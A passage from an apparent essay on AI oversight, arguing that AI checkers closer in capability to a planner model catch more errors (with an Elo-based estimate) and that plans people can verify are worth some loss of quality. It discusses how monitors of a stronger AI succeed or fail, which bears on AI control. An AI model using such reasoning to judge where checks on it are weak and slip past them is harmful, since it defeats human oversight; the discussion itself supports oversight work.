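Adding AI checkers closer to the planner's ability also takes few extra resources. In a game that favours neither side, the Elo formula implies that halving a 400-point gap between planner and checker raises the chance of a successful check from 9 to 24 per cent. Different models often make the same mistakes, so their approval should count for little. Their objections are more useful because a person or a fixed program can follow them up.

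The objection is strongest when the benefit depends on reasoning that nobody can test beforehand. The hospital may be turning down the better plan when it refuses to move intensive care first, but it loses little, because a slightly worse sequence still delivers the new supply. It would lose far more if no plan that people could check would achieve the goal. Somebody would then have to decide how far the benefit justified trusting a plan that nobody could check. Structural engineers have little experience of that decision, because their checkers could usually have done the designer's job.
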